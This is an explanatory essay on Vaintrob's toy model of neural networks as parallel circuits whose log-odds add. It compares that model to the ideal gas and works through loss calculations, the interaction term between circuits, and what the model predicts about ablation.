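# Toy models and ideal-gas-like models of neural networks

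## Logits, circuits, toy models and the ideal gas

A toy model keeps only a few properties of a complex system, so that a person can work out its behaviour in full. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks rely on toy models because the networks are too large to follow by hand. A modern language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, which its makers did not choose one by one. One toy model treats a network as a handful of separate circuits that work in parallel, and the network adds up their outputs. Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on the theory of neural networks, compared this model to the ideal gas of physics in January 2025. Other models treat neurons or weights as a gas more literally, or describe how a network fits many features into a small space.

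### From an input to a loss

A network that classifies photographs as cat or dog receives each photograph as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The next layer does the same with the results. The last layer outputs two numbers, called logits, one for each answer. A logit can be negative or larger than one, and it means little on its own.

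The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits. To get the probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, a procedure called softmax. Suppose the logit for cat is 3.2 and the logit for dog is 1.0. The exponentials are 24.53 and 2.72, so the probability of cat is 24.53 / 27.25, or 90%. Adding 100 to both logits would not change this, because it would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, concludes that, in general, the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. With only two answers, that ratio is the odds, and its logarithm is the log-odds. Here the log-odds are 2.2 and the odds are about nine to one.

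| Probability of cat | Odds | Log-odds | Loss if it is a cat | Loss if it is a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Negative log-odds mean the dog is more likely. The log-odds scale stretches out the region near certainty. Going from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 units, and going from 90% to 99% adds another 2.4, although the second step is much smaller in percentage points.

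The last two columns give the cross-entropy loss, the score that training tries to lower. For one photograph it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, in units called nats. For n photographs it is the average,

loss = −(1/n) Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ],

where p is the probability of cat and y is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. The teaching page *Logistic Regression and Backpropagation* arrives at the same expression, as a sum instead of an average, by asking how probable the whole set of correct labels is under the model. Lowering the loss and making the true labels more probable are therefore the same thing.

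This loss penalizes overconfidence as well as ignorance. For example, a network might be unable to distinguish between the photographs in a large set, 90% of which show cats and the rest dogs. If it gives each photograph a 90% probability of being a cat, its average loss is 0.33. If it gives 99%, the average rises to 0.47 because the loss on each dog is so large, and if it gives 50%, the average is 0.69. The average loss is lowest when the probability matches the observed frequency, and a predictor whose probabilities match in this way is calibrated.

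According to Vaintrob, it makes sense to speak of frequencies even though each photograph shows either a cat or a dog, because a network learns only some of the features on which the correct answer depends. If it has learned the shape of the ears and little else, photographs with the same ears will include some cats and some dogs, and the best it can do is output the true log-odds for ears of that shape. Lowe, Earle and colleagues note in *Logical Activation Functions* that researchers commonly understand the outputs of neurons deeper inside a network as logits too, each a log-odds score for the presence of some feature in the input.

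### Circuits, ablation and weight decay

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand a network by reverse-engineering its internal computations (Yao, 2024). Researchers usually explain a network in terms of circuits, which are parts of the network that each carry out an identifiable piece of its computation. In a language model, the components of a circuit are often attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information held at each word. For instance, researchers might study how a model completes the sentence "John and Mary went to a shop, and John handed a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" measures how much more strongly the model predicts "Mary" than "John".

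In the parallel-circuits model, a circuit usually runs from the input to the logits. In the cat-and-dog network, one circuit might respond to ears and another to noses, each pushing the two logits up or down. Calling such a circuit a black box means that the theorist ignores its inner workings and considers only what it contributes to the logits.

Researchers measure what a circuit contributes by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network and observing how the output changes. The crudest method is to set the part's output to zero. But the rest of the network may never receive a zero there in normal use, so researchers often substitute the part's average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input. Suppose that overwriting the ear circuit cuts the log-odds of cat from 2.2 to 0.8, which lowers the probability from 90% to 69%. The ear circuit then contributed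 1.4 units on that photograph, with everything else in place. The parallel-circuits model assumes that it would still contribute 1.4 units without the nose circuit, which this ablation doesn't test.

A network learns by small adjustments to its weights, each meant to lower the loss. With weight decay, the training procedure also penalises the size of the weights, typically through the sum of their squares times a small constant, so a weight stays large only if it lowers the loss by enough to outweigh the penalty. The table shows why this matters for confidence. A network that gives 99% to the right answer still has a loss of 0.01, which it can reduce by inflating its logits without learning anything more about cats. Weight decay discourages this by penalising the larger weights used to inflate the logits.

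### Toy models and intuition pumps

*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) gives an account of toy models that also applies outside consciousness research. Toy models keep only what a specific theoretical question requires, and they rely on many idealisations, which are assumptions that users know to be false but make to keep the model tractable or clear. One example is the Ising model of a magnet, which treats each particle as a point on a grid that is either up or down and interacts only with its immediate neighbours. Although real magnets are far more complicated, the model reproduces the sudden loss of magnetisation at a critical temperature. Another example is the Lotka-Volterra equations for predators and prey, which make the numbers of foxes and rabbits rise and fall without including weather, disease or other species.

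Albantakis takes from Reutlinger and colleagues a distinction between embedded toy models, which sit inside an established theory, and autonomous ones, which do not. The Ising model is embedded in statistical mechanics, while the predator-prey equations are autonomous because ecology has no complete theory. Users of an embedded model can often work out from the surrounding theory where the idealisations will fail. Toy models of neural networks mostly lack that help. They can borrow exact results from probability theory, but there is no settled theory of trained networks from which to work out when the borrowed assumptions hold. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a well-known example, starts from the fact that single neurons often do not correspond to single recognisable features.

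Albantakis places toy models between realistic simulations, which can become as opaque as the thing they simulate, and thought experiments, which usually contain no mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called certain thought experiments "intuition pumps". Goldberg, in *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C. Dennett*, quotes his definition of them as "little stories designed to provoke a heartfelt, table-thumping intuition" about the thesis being defended. The term began as a criticism when Dennett used it in 1980 against John Searle's Chinese room, a story about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. According to Dennett, as quoted in *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an intuition pump is typically a persuader or a teaching tool, not "an engine of discovery".

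He later grew fonder of them. In Brockman (1996), *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*, he called them stories, not arguments, and said they were fine when people use them correctly but open to misuse. His check was to "turn the knobs" by varying the story's details to see whether the intuition survives.

Vaintrob himself used Dennett's term for the picture of a network that performs as well as possible with the few features it has learned. The term is fair, but a toy model can also give testable predictions. Changing a quantity in the model, such as the number of circuits or the strength of each, changes a prediction that researchers can calculate and compare with a real network.

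### The ideal gas

An ideal gas consists of point particles, which have mass but no size, flying about in a container. They neither attract nor repel one another. They bounce off the walls without losing energy, and their countless small impacts add up to a steady pressure. From these assumptions physicists derive a single law:

PV = NkT

P is the pressure, V the volume of the container, N the number of particles and T the temperature in kelvin, measured from absolute zero. Boltzmann's constant, k, is about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin and converts temperature into energy per particle. The law holds for any kind of particle, and it can be used without knowing where any individual particle is.

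The ideal gas law applies well to a car tyre. The volume hardly changes and no air escapes, so the pressure rises in proportion to the absolute temperature. If a drive warms the air from 10°C to 40°C (283 to 313 kelvin), the absolute pressure rises by about 11%. A gauge that read 2.2 bar before the drive will then read a little over 2.5 bar, because gauges leave out the 1 bar of atmospheric pressure.

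Real molecules take up room and attract one another, and physicists have corrections for both. Without attraction, the ideal gas model misses a whole phase of matter as well as getting some numbers slightly wrong. Nitrogen at atmospheric pressure becomes a liquid at about 77 kelvin because its molecules attract one another. An ideal gas only shrinks as it cools, and it never condenses at any values of P, V, N and T.

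### Vaintrob's proposal

At the start of 2025 Vaintrob was working at PIBBSS, a research organisation since renamed Principles of Intelligence. The organisation's *Introducing PIRAMID* (2026) names him as the leader of a learning theory team in a new division that applies statistical physics to interpretability. On 2 January, in *My January alignment theory Nanowrimo*, Vaintrob (2025) promised at least three posts a week that month on LessWrong, a forum where much informal work on AI safety appears. He told readers to expect draft-quality writing, possibly with mistakes. The series opened with *Grammars, subgrammars, and combinatorics of generalization*, on how complex systems of rules can grow out of simple ones. The post on logits and parallel circuits, which followed later in January, is a sketch and reports no new experiment.

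Under this proposal, a separate circuit for each of a few features computes its own best guess at the log-odds of the answer, and the network then adds the guesses. Vaintrob compares the circuits to well-calibrated forecasters who draw on different information. The right way to pool such forecasts is to multiply their odds, which is equivalent to adding their log-odds. Neural networks are built mostly from addition, and he takes this to be the real reason logits suit them.

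The idea of many processes running at once is much older. In the chapter that Brockman published, Dennett praises Pandemonium, an early program by Oliver Selfridge in which many semi-independent "demons" competed for each problem until one won. In Vaintrob's model, every circuit's contribution is instead included in the total.

Vaintrob explains his choice of the ideal gas by his view that science looks for interesting behaviour in minimally interesting models, and that it is a bonus when a model also approximates some part of reality. For example, the thermodynamics of superconductors has a surprising amount in common with that of ideal gases, and biologists learn about humans from fruit flies. Others who want a science of neural networks have also looked to the history of thermodynamics. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a 2025 talk, points out that high-pressure steam engines were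 in use decades before thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases explained their behaviour. That history is encouraging for the general ambition, but it doesn't show that the ideal gas is the right model.

Both models rest on the idealisation that their parts do not interact, but the likeness is otherwise loose. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, so the peculiarities of any one molecule have a negligible effect on the average. A network may have only two or five parallel circuits for a task, all different, which is too few for their differences to average out. In this respect the gas is a better match for mean-field theory, a later approach. *Mean field sequence* uses it to treat the neurons themselves "somewhat like particles in a gas".

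Vaintrob wrote that the additive picture is neither a theorem nor even a soft law, and that it breaks as soon as the network or the features become at all complicated. He claimed only that some circuits combine this way in several known cases, including simple image classifiers and networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock). He also made a bolder guess, based on indirect evidence, that every nontrivial network has at least some layers that behave roughly like such a sum. But he allowed the "circuits" in that sum to be huge tangles of other machinery, which makes the guess more plausible but less informative. In a sequel from the same month, *The generalization phase diagram*, he conceded that even very simple networks don't divide neatly into distinct circuits, if only because some parts work in sequence and others in parallel.

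Anyone who reasons with the model has to decide what it can leave out. The ideal gas model leaves out the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. The model of the cat-and-dog network leaves out what happens inside each circuit and any overlap between the evidence from the ears and the evidence from the nose. The next step is to derive predictions, preferably numerical ones, because a model without predictions is only an intuition pump. The predictions then have to be tested. A researcher could ablate the ear circuit on many photographs, with and without the nose circuit in place, and check whether the log-odds change by the same amount in both cases. The changes will not match exactly, so the researcher also has to check whether the error is small compared with the effect the model is meant to explain. The error for the tyre is a fraction of one per cent against a rise of 11%,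 but the error for a neural network has to be measured on that network.

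## Setting up the simplest model: parallel circuits whose log-odds are added

### A fixed answer that looks random

Suppose someone flips 101 fair coins, and the answer is 1 if at least 51 land heads and 0 otherwise. The coins fully determine the answer, but a network that has learned to read only one of them still has to guess. When that coin shows heads, the answer is 1 about 54% of the time, and the network minimizes its average loss by outputting the matching log-odds, 0.16. If the network reads two coins and both show heads, the probability rises to 58% and the log-odds to 0.32.

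Vaintrob's model starts from the same situation, where the unread coins stand for the features a network has not learned. He assumes a very large training set, so frequencies in the data match those in the world. He also admits that real features do not divide neatly into learnable and unlearnable ones, and that a network may be unable to compute the ideal function even of the features it has learned.

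Circuit 1 outputs L1, the best log-odds given only feature 1, and circuit 2 outputs L2, the best log-odds given only feature 2. The network outputs L1 + L2. In the coin example, each circuit outputs about +0.16 for heads and −0.16 for tails. For two heads, the network outputs 0.319, a probability of 57.91%, while the exact log-odds are 0.321, a probability of 57.96%.

In the same game with three coins, one head makes the answer 1 three times out of four, so each circuit that sees a head outputs odds of 3 to 1. If two coins are heads, the answer is certain to be 1, because the third coin can't change the majority. But adding the two log-odds gives odds of only 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%, so the method that was almost perfect with 101 coins is badly wrong with three.

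### Alice and Bob

Vaintrob compares circuits to two forecasters, Alice and Bob. If they always agree exactly, the second adds no information. They are most useful together when both are calibrated and their information is as independent as possible. In his version with a crowd, n calibrated, independent forecasters who each give odds of 2 to 1 jointly justify odds of 2ⁿ to 1. Five of them would reach 32 to 1, or 97%, although each alone gives only 67%.

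He gives the rule of multiplying odds without a proof, and a reader asked in the comments for a formal statement. Bayes' rule supplies one. Let L0 be the log-odds of answer 1 before anyone has looked at the input, and let P(x1|1) be the frequency of the value x1 for feature 1 among inputs whose answer is 1. Then

L1 = L0 + log [ P(x1|1) / P(x1|0) ],

and L2 has the same form. Someone who saw both features would instead output

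L(1,2) = L0 + log [ P(x1,x2|1) / P(x1,x2|0) ].

The sum L1 + L2 differs from this in two ways. It counts L0 twice, and it uses the separate frequencies of the two features where the joint frequency belongs. Correcting for both gives

L(1,2) = L1 + L2 − L0 + J, where

J = log [ P(x1,x2|1) / (P(x1|1) P(x2|1)) ] − log [ P(x1,x2|0) / (P(x1|0) P(x2|0)) ].

This identity holds for any two features, however they are related. The only difficult term is J, the interaction term. If the features are conditionally independent given the answer, their joint frequency under each answer equals the product of their separate frequencies, so both logarithms are zero and J is zero. J can also be zero when the features depend on each other, if the dependence is equally strong under both answers. J plays a role comparable to that of the forces between molecules in an imperfect gas.

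The coins show how conditional independence differs from ordinary independence. They are independent of one another, but once the majority is known to be heads, a tail on the first coin makes a head on the second more likely. With 101 coins this effect is tiny, and J is 0.002 for two heads. With three coins, two heads rule out answer 0, so J is infinite.

For n conditionally independent circuits the same steps give

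L = L1 + L2 + … + Ln − (n − 1) L0.

If there are more than two possible answers, the formula holds for the log-odds between any two of them. If the circuits are not conditionally independent, three or more can also interact at once, so checking every pair of circuits is not enough.

### The same sum in statistics and codebreaking

Statisticians added evidence this way long before neural networks used logits. The log-likelihood ratio in the formula for L1 is what I. J. Good called the weight of evidence. Good worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, and Turing needed to combine many small clues about whether a guess was right. Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the basic rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Turing measured evidence in bans, which use base-10 logarithms, and in decibans, which are tenths of a ban. A circuit that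 raises a probability from 50% to 99% supplies about 20 decibans.

*The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) combines two pieces of evidence by adding the weight of the first to the weight of the second given the first. In those terms, J is the change in the second circuit's weight of evidence once the first circuit's evidence is known. Good's example of nearly independent evidence is a criminal trial in which the prosecution might try to show motive, opportunity and ability. He also mentions interactions of various orders between weights of evidence, which correspond to J and its equivalents for larger groups of circuits.

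The sum of many small independent weights is roughly normally distributed, and Turing showed that its variance, in natural-logarithm units, must then be twice its mean. Suppose the evidence for a true hypothesis averages 16 decibans, a factor of 40. In one case out of six it will come to less than 4 decibans, a factor of 2.5, and in another one out of six it will exceed 28. Good called this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" because it shows how easily evidence can favor the wrong hypothesis. The total log-odds in a network with many weak circuits would vary just as much, even if every circuit were calibrated.

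In machine learning, the model most resembles the naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that all its features are conditionally independent given the answer. The lecture slides *Bayesian Learning* (2017) show that, when there are two possible answers, this classifier adds a constant to a weighted sum of its features and applies the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. A single artificial neuron can do the same computation. Naive Bayes classifiers need little computation and are often useful, but real features tend to carry overlapping information, so the resulting probabilities are often far too confident.

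Vaintrob tentatively believes that the designers of early networks chose logits because they knew this fact from statistics. *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks* (Baum and Wilczek, 1988) gives this some support. It proposed treating the values of output neurons as probabilities and training on the log likelihood instead of the "error". According to the abstract, this would provide a satisfactory conceptual footing and very likely make learning more efficient. Statistics did therefore influence the choice, but perhaps not for the reason Vaintrob prefers, since the abstract doesn't mention adding independent evidence.

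### Counting the prior once

Plain addition, as Vaintrob describes it, leaves out the −L0. This is harmless if the two answers are equally common, because L0 is then zero, but it is a serious error for a rare event. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and Alice and Bob, with conditionally independent information, each put it at 50%. Adding their log-odds gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the joint forecast would also be 50%. But each has evidence that multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. Applying both factors to the starting odds gives 9:1, so the right answer is 90%.

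The crowd example has the same gap. If the event happens two times in three, forecasters who say 2 to 1 are only repeating the base rate. Their joint forecast should then be 2 to 1 no matter how many forecasters there are, but multiplying the odds from five of them would give 32 to 1.

According to Good, the statistician Harold Jeffreys also used this shortcut, always assuming even initial odds so that the weight of evidence equalled the logarithm of the final odds. An example in Arbital's online guide *Bayes' rule* adds −1, +2 and +1 bits of evidence (in logarithms to base 2) to a starting belief of 0, or even odds, to get 2 bits, or 80%. The starting 0 is the prior, which is included in the sum once. With a prior of 10%, the same evidence would give only 31%.

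A network can easily make this correction. The term −(n − 1)L0 is the same for every input, and the output layer normally includes a bias, a trained constant added to the logits. With three circuits and a prior of 10%, the bias must be about +4.4. Omitting the term therefore matters little when the model is used to describe a trained network, but it makes Vaintrob's rule wrong as general advice to forecasters.

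It does matter for ablation. Suppose a researcher sets the third circuit's output to zero. The two remaining circuits need a bias of +2.2, but the network still has +4.4, so its log-odds are too high by 2.2 on every input. This makes the rare answer's odds nine times too large, an error unrelated to the third circuit's feature. Replacing the circuit's output with L0, the log-odds given by the base rate alone, removes the error. Alternatively, each circuit might output only its weight of evidence, L1 − L0 and so on, with L0 in the bias. Zero would then be the right replacement. The intact network makes the same predictions under either arrangement, so a researcher cannot tell from its predictions alone which one it uses.

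### Independent evidence overlaps

In Vaintrob's second definition of his ideal forecasters, Alice's knowledge does not overlap with Bob's, where knowledge is measured as mutual information with the state of the world. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. For example, learning the result of a fair coin flip removes one bit of uncertainty. Vaintrob presents this definition as equivalent to conditional independence, but the two are not equivalent when the state of the world is the answer the forecasters are trying to predict.

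Suppose two sensors each report a fair coin flip correctly 99% of the time and make their errors independently. They satisfy conditional independence exactly, so adding their log-odds is correct. Their information still overlaps, because each sensor carries about 0.92 bits about the flip and the flip contains only one bit. Together they carry 0.98 bits, so adding their separate contributions to get 1.84 bits counts 0.86 bits twice.

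Neuroscientists who study how groups of neurons represent a stimulus have had to distinguish these ideas. Schneidman, Bialek and Berry (2003), in *Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Population Codes*, describe three kinds of independence: two neurons may be independent in their overall activity, independent once the stimulus is known, or independent in the sense that the information they carry adds up. A formula in *Information-Theoretical Analysis of the Neural Code in the Rodent Temporal Lobe* connects the three. The information two variables together provide about the answer, minus the sum of the information each provides alone, equals their mutual information once the answer is known minus their overall mutual information. If the variables are conditionally independent, their mutual information once the answer is known is zero. The overlap then equals their overall mutual information,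 which is 0.86 bits for the sensors.

Nor is this a peculiarity of very accurate sensors. If a fraction p of inputs has answer 1, conditional independence implies

P(x1,x2) − P(x1)P(x2) = p(1 − p) [P(x1|1) − P(x1|0)] [P(x2|1) − P(x2|0)].

A circuit is useful only if its feature has different frequencies under the two answers. For two useful circuits, the right-hand side is therefore non-zero for some pair of values, so the features are correlated overall. In a task with two answers, two conditionally independent circuits therefore overlap unless at least one of them is useless. The coins are independent overall and each is useful, so they cannot be conditionally independent.

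We can also describe what the second sensor adds using Williams and Beer's (2010) *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, which divides the information from two sources into a part that only one source has, a part that both have, and a part available only from the combination. The paper measures the shared part by taking the smaller of the amounts that the two sources provide for each possible answer, then averaging over the answers. For the two sensors, this gives 0.92 shared bits, nothing unique to either sensor, and 0.06 bits from the combination. On this account, the second sensor adds knowledge of whether it agrees with the first.

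The mistake doesn't affect the addition rule, which needs only conditional independence, but it could mislead someone who looks for parallel circuits in a trained network. In the cat-and-dog network, the outputs of a good ear circuit and a good nose circuit should be strongly correlated over all photographs, because both are high for cats. If the circuits are parallel, their outputs should be uncorrelated among the cats alone and among the dogs alone.

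### Two copies of one circuit

The simplest way to violate conditional independence is to use the same evidence twice. Suppose the two answers are equally common and a circuit is right 99% of the time. It outputs log-odds of +4.6 or −4.6, and its average loss is 0.056 nats. If the network learns a second copy of this circuit and adds the two outputs, the log-odds double to ±9.2, which corresponds to 99.99% confidence. But the copy adds no new evidence, so the network is still wrong on 1% of inputs. Its loss on each of those inputs is now about 9.2 nats, which raises the average loss from 0.056 to 0.092 nats.

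Good treats the same error as a matter of justice in jury trials. Jurors should not hold it against the accused that he is on trial, because the reasons for trying him overlap with the evidence they are about to hear. Evidence that has already been counted has zero weight the second time. For the copied circuit, J must therefore cancel the second contribution exactly. When the circuit outputs +4.6, J is −4.6, which gives the correct total of 4.6.

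A trained network can correct this with an output weight of one half on each copy. Training on the loss alone only requires the two weights to sum to 1, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same loss. Weight decay favours equal weights, because they have the smallest sum of squares.

Circuits in a trained network are more likely to share some of their errors than all of them. In the table, two circuits are each right 99% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and the fraction of cases where both are wrong varies. One of these circuits alone has a loss of 0.056.

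| How often both are wrong | Correct weight on each | Loss with plain addition | Loss with correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 0.5% | 0.57 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| 1% (copies) | 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

Plain addition works well when the circuits are only slightly dependent. Even when they are wrong together ten times as often as they would be by chance, its loss is only about 0.001 nats higher than that of the best possible combination (0.0218 against 0.0204). When they share half their errors, plain addition loses nearly all the benefit of the second circuit. Constant weights correct the sum exactly in every row only because this example is so symmetrical. If two circuits overlapped on some kinds of photograph and not on others, no fixed pair of weights would be right for both.

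The repair also undermines the assumption that each circuit contributes the log-odds that its own evidence justifies. Training adjusts all the circuits together to reduce the loss of their sum, and nothing forces each circuit's contribution to be right on its own. With two copies at half weight, each contributes 2.3, though its evidence justifies 4.6. Ablating one copy would lower the probability of the right answer from 99% to 91%, because the remaining copy has all the evidence it needs but too small an output weight. A researcher who saw this drop might wrongly conclude that the ablated copy supplied evidence the network otherwise lacked.

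People who combine the opinions of human experts face the same problem, but they usually average where Vaintrob adds. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews many proposals, including the logarithmic opinion pool, which raises each expert's probability to a power and multiplies the results, with powers that sum to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is a weighted average of the experts' log-odds. Two experts at 99% give a pooled forecast of 99%, which is right if they are copies of each other and too low if they are independent. Geoffrey Hinton's products of experts, a related method, multiplies the distributions of several models and rescales the result. It doesn't require powers that sum to one, so it is closer to Vaintrob's sum.

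One argument for averaging log-odds is that it counts shared evidence only once. Suppose Alice and Bob read the same news report, and each raises their log-odds by 1. The average goes up by 1, as it should, but the sum goes up by 2. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* derives the logarithmic pool from the requirement that a group should reach the same result whether its members update on shared data before or after pooling their opinions. An average also needs no correction for the prior, because if every expert reports the base rate, the average is the base rate.

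Real forecasters seem to fall between copies and independent sources. The post *Aggregating forecasts* describes averaging the forecasters' log-odds and then multiplying the average by a factor fitted to data. The best factor is estimated to be between 1.2 and 3.9. With an even prior, it would be 1 for copies and 10 for ten calibrated, independent forecasters. The fitted factor also depends on how over- or underconfident the forecasters are, so it doesn't only measure how much information they share. A network's output weights combine these two effects in the same way.

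### Exclusive-or

Two inputs can together provide evidence that neither provides alone. For example, the exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, knowing one of them still leaves a 50% chance that the output is 1. Williams and Beer use this as their example of pure synergy, in which all the information about the output comes from the combination of inputs.

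If one circuit reads only the first input and another reads only the second, each can do no better than log-odds of 0. Their sum, weighted or not, is then 0 on every input. Suppose the answer matches the exclusive-or 99% of the time, so that the correct log-odds are finite. They are 4.6 when the inputs differ and −4.6 when they are equal, and all of this comes from J. J adds evidence that is missing from the sum here, whereas with copies it cancels evidence that the sum has counted twice.

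As long as the circuits' outputs are added, the network fails even if each circuit can output something other than its own best log-odds. Let the first circuit output any function f of its input and the second any function g of its input. For the network to give the right answers, f(0) + g(1) and f(1) + g(0) must be above some threshold, and f(0) + g(0) and f(1) + g(1) must be below it. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two.

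One remedy is a circuit that uses both inputs, which a network with a hidden layer can easily form. The parallel-circuits model can then treat the comparison of the two inputs as a single feature. The same is true of modular addition, which for modulus 2 is exclusive-or. Whatever the modulus, if all numbers are equally likely, either number alone carries no information about the sum, so each circuit that contributes separately to the answer must use both.

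Lowe and colleagues take a different approach, with operations on log-odds that correspond to the logical operators AND, OR and XNOR (exclusive-or reversed, so that it is true when the inputs agree). For independent propositions with log-odds a and b, the log-odds that both are true or both are false come to

log [ (1 + e^(a+b)) / (e^a + e^b) ].

If a and b are both 4.6, the result is 3.9, or 98%, whereas addition would give 9.2. Addition combines two pieces of evidence about the same proposition, while the logical operators build a new proposition out of two others. A neuron deep inside a network may do either, so adding its inputs isn't necessarily the right way to combine them, even if they look like logits.

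A theorist can always remove an interaction by merging the circuits involved into one. This makes the model more accurate but less explanatory, because the model doesn't describe what happens inside a circuit. If every circuit is merged, the whole network is a single circuit, J never arises, and the model explains nothing about how the network works. The model is informative only if a network divides into several circuits that are each simpler than the whole and have small interactions.

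## Deriving its predictions about loss and confidence

If the circuits are calibrated and conditionally independent, the addition rule determines the network's average loss as well as its output. A theorist can therefore calculate how much each extra circuit lowers the loss before examining any network. Vaintrob's estimate uses circuits that each give odds of 100 to 1, so each is right about 99% of the time. Two circuits that agree give odds of 10,000 to 1, and three give 1,000,000 to 1. At high confidence the loss is roughly one divided by the odds, so he estimates a loss of about 1/10,000 for a network with two circuits and 1/1,000,000 for a network with three. He concludes that networks that solve the same task with different numbers of circuits should end up with widely separated losses.

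### Disagreements dominate the average

The multiplication is correct, but it describes only the inputs on which every circuit is right. To get the average, suppose the two answers are equally common and each circuit always outputs log-odds of +4.6 or −4.6. Each circuit's chance of being right is p = 100/101.

| Circuits | How many are right | Share of inputs | Loss on each input | Contribution to the average |
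|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.01% | 0.00995 | 0.009852 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99% | 4.62 | 0.045694 |
| 2 | 2 | 98.03% | 0.0001 | 0.000098 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.96% | 0.693 | 0.013590 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0098% | 9.21 | 0.000903 |
| 3 | 3 | 97.06% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.91% | 0.00995 | 0.000290 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.029% | 4.62 | 0.001344 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | 0.000013 |

The contributions add up to a loss of 0.0555 nats for one circuit, 0.0146 for two and 0.00165 for three. Two circuits disagree on fewer than one input in fifty, but those inputs account for 93% of the loss, because the log-odds cancel and the network gives both answers equal probability. With three circuits, 82% of the loss comes from the one input in about 3,400 on which exactly two are wrong.

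The true average is therefore about 146 times Vaintrob's figure for two circuits and 1,650 times his figure for three. The logarithmic corrections he set aside as unimportant don't explain the gap, because they matter for inputs on which both circuits are wrong, and those inputs add only 0.0009 to the average. His figures are still right for a typical input, since 97% of inputs to the three-circuit network have a loss of one in a million.

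The fall is still exponential. If n is even, the chance of an exact tie is the number of ways to split n circuits evenly, times (p(1 − p)) to the power n/2. The number of even splits is close to 2ⁿ / √(πn/2), so for large n each extra circuit multiplies the chance of a tie by about

2√(p(1 − p)).

The probability of a near-tie shrinks at the same rate, and lopsided votes contribute little to the loss. For these circuits the factor is 0.198, so in the long run each added circuit cuts the loss about fivefold, whereas the post's figures imply a hundredfold. The early steps are uneven because an odd-numbered circuit can break a tie. The second circuit divides the loss by 3.8 and the third by almost nine. The second leaves accuracy at 99.01% because it turns some right answers and some wrong ones into coin flips.

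Accuracy alone doesn't determine the factor. A circuit that is certain and right on 98% of inputs, and outputs 0 on the other 2%, where the network has to guess, is also right 99% of the time. But two such circuits never contradict each other, and n of them have an average loss of 0.69 × 0.02ⁿ, so each added circuit multiplies the loss by 0.02. For independent circuits that are right 99% of the time, the long-run factor always lies between 0.02 and 0.2. It is closer to 0.02 when the circuits' doubt is more concentrated on the inputs they get wrong.

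Vaintrob's qualitative conclusion still holds, but his figures are not reliable for counting circuits. His rule implies that a network with a loss of 1/10,000 has two circuits, but getting below that loss takes five circuits that are always equally confident, or three that abstain when uncertain.

### What removing a circuit does

The table can also be used in reverse to predict the effects of ablation. When a reader of the post said that the argument about loss scales was hard to follow, Vaintrob replied with two simplified pictures. In the first, each correct classification comes from a single circuit, which has either memorised that input or learned something general, so removing circuits reduces accuracy additively. In the second, several general circuits contribute to classifying the same input, so the effects of removing them multiply.

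Suppose ten circuits each handle a different tenth of the inputs. If one is removed, the model guesses at random between two answers on that tenth, which lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points and adds 0.07 nats to the average loss. Removing another has the same effect again, regardless of the order.

Suppose three circuits, each with odds of 100 to 1, share every input. Since the answers are equally common, a researcher can remove a circuit by setting its output to zero. Removing the circuits one by one raises the loss from 0.00165 to 0.0146, 0.0555 and finally 0.693, multiplying it by roughly 9, 4 and 12. On an input where all three circuits are right, each removal divides the odds by exactly 100. Vaintrob wrote that accuracy degrades multiplicatively in this case, which is imprecise. Accuracy falls from 99.97% to 99.01% with the first removal, stays there with the second, and drops to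 50% with the third. A researcher who watched only accuracy would see it fall by about one percentage point after removing two of the three circuits, and might conclude that those two did nothing.

Comparing the damage on each input distinguishes the two accounts better than any average does. If each circuit handles its own inputs, different ablations harm predictions on different photographs, whereas if the circuits work in parallel, every ablation lowers the log-odds on the same photographs, including those the network still classifies correctly.

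Vaintrob thinks that a lot of work in machine learning considers only the additive picture. He calls the multiplicative one "the info-theoretic default", though he expects both to occur at once. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) makes a similar distinction using terms from genetics. It supposes that larger networks do better because they acquire more "quanta", discrete pieces of knowledge or skill. A prediction is monogenic if a single quantum determines how well the network does on it, and polygenic if several do. On an artificial task made of many separate subtasks, every prediction was monogenic. In natural language, the loss on most tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model predicts) fell at several scales, which suggests that most are polygenic, although for some tokens it fell in a single step.

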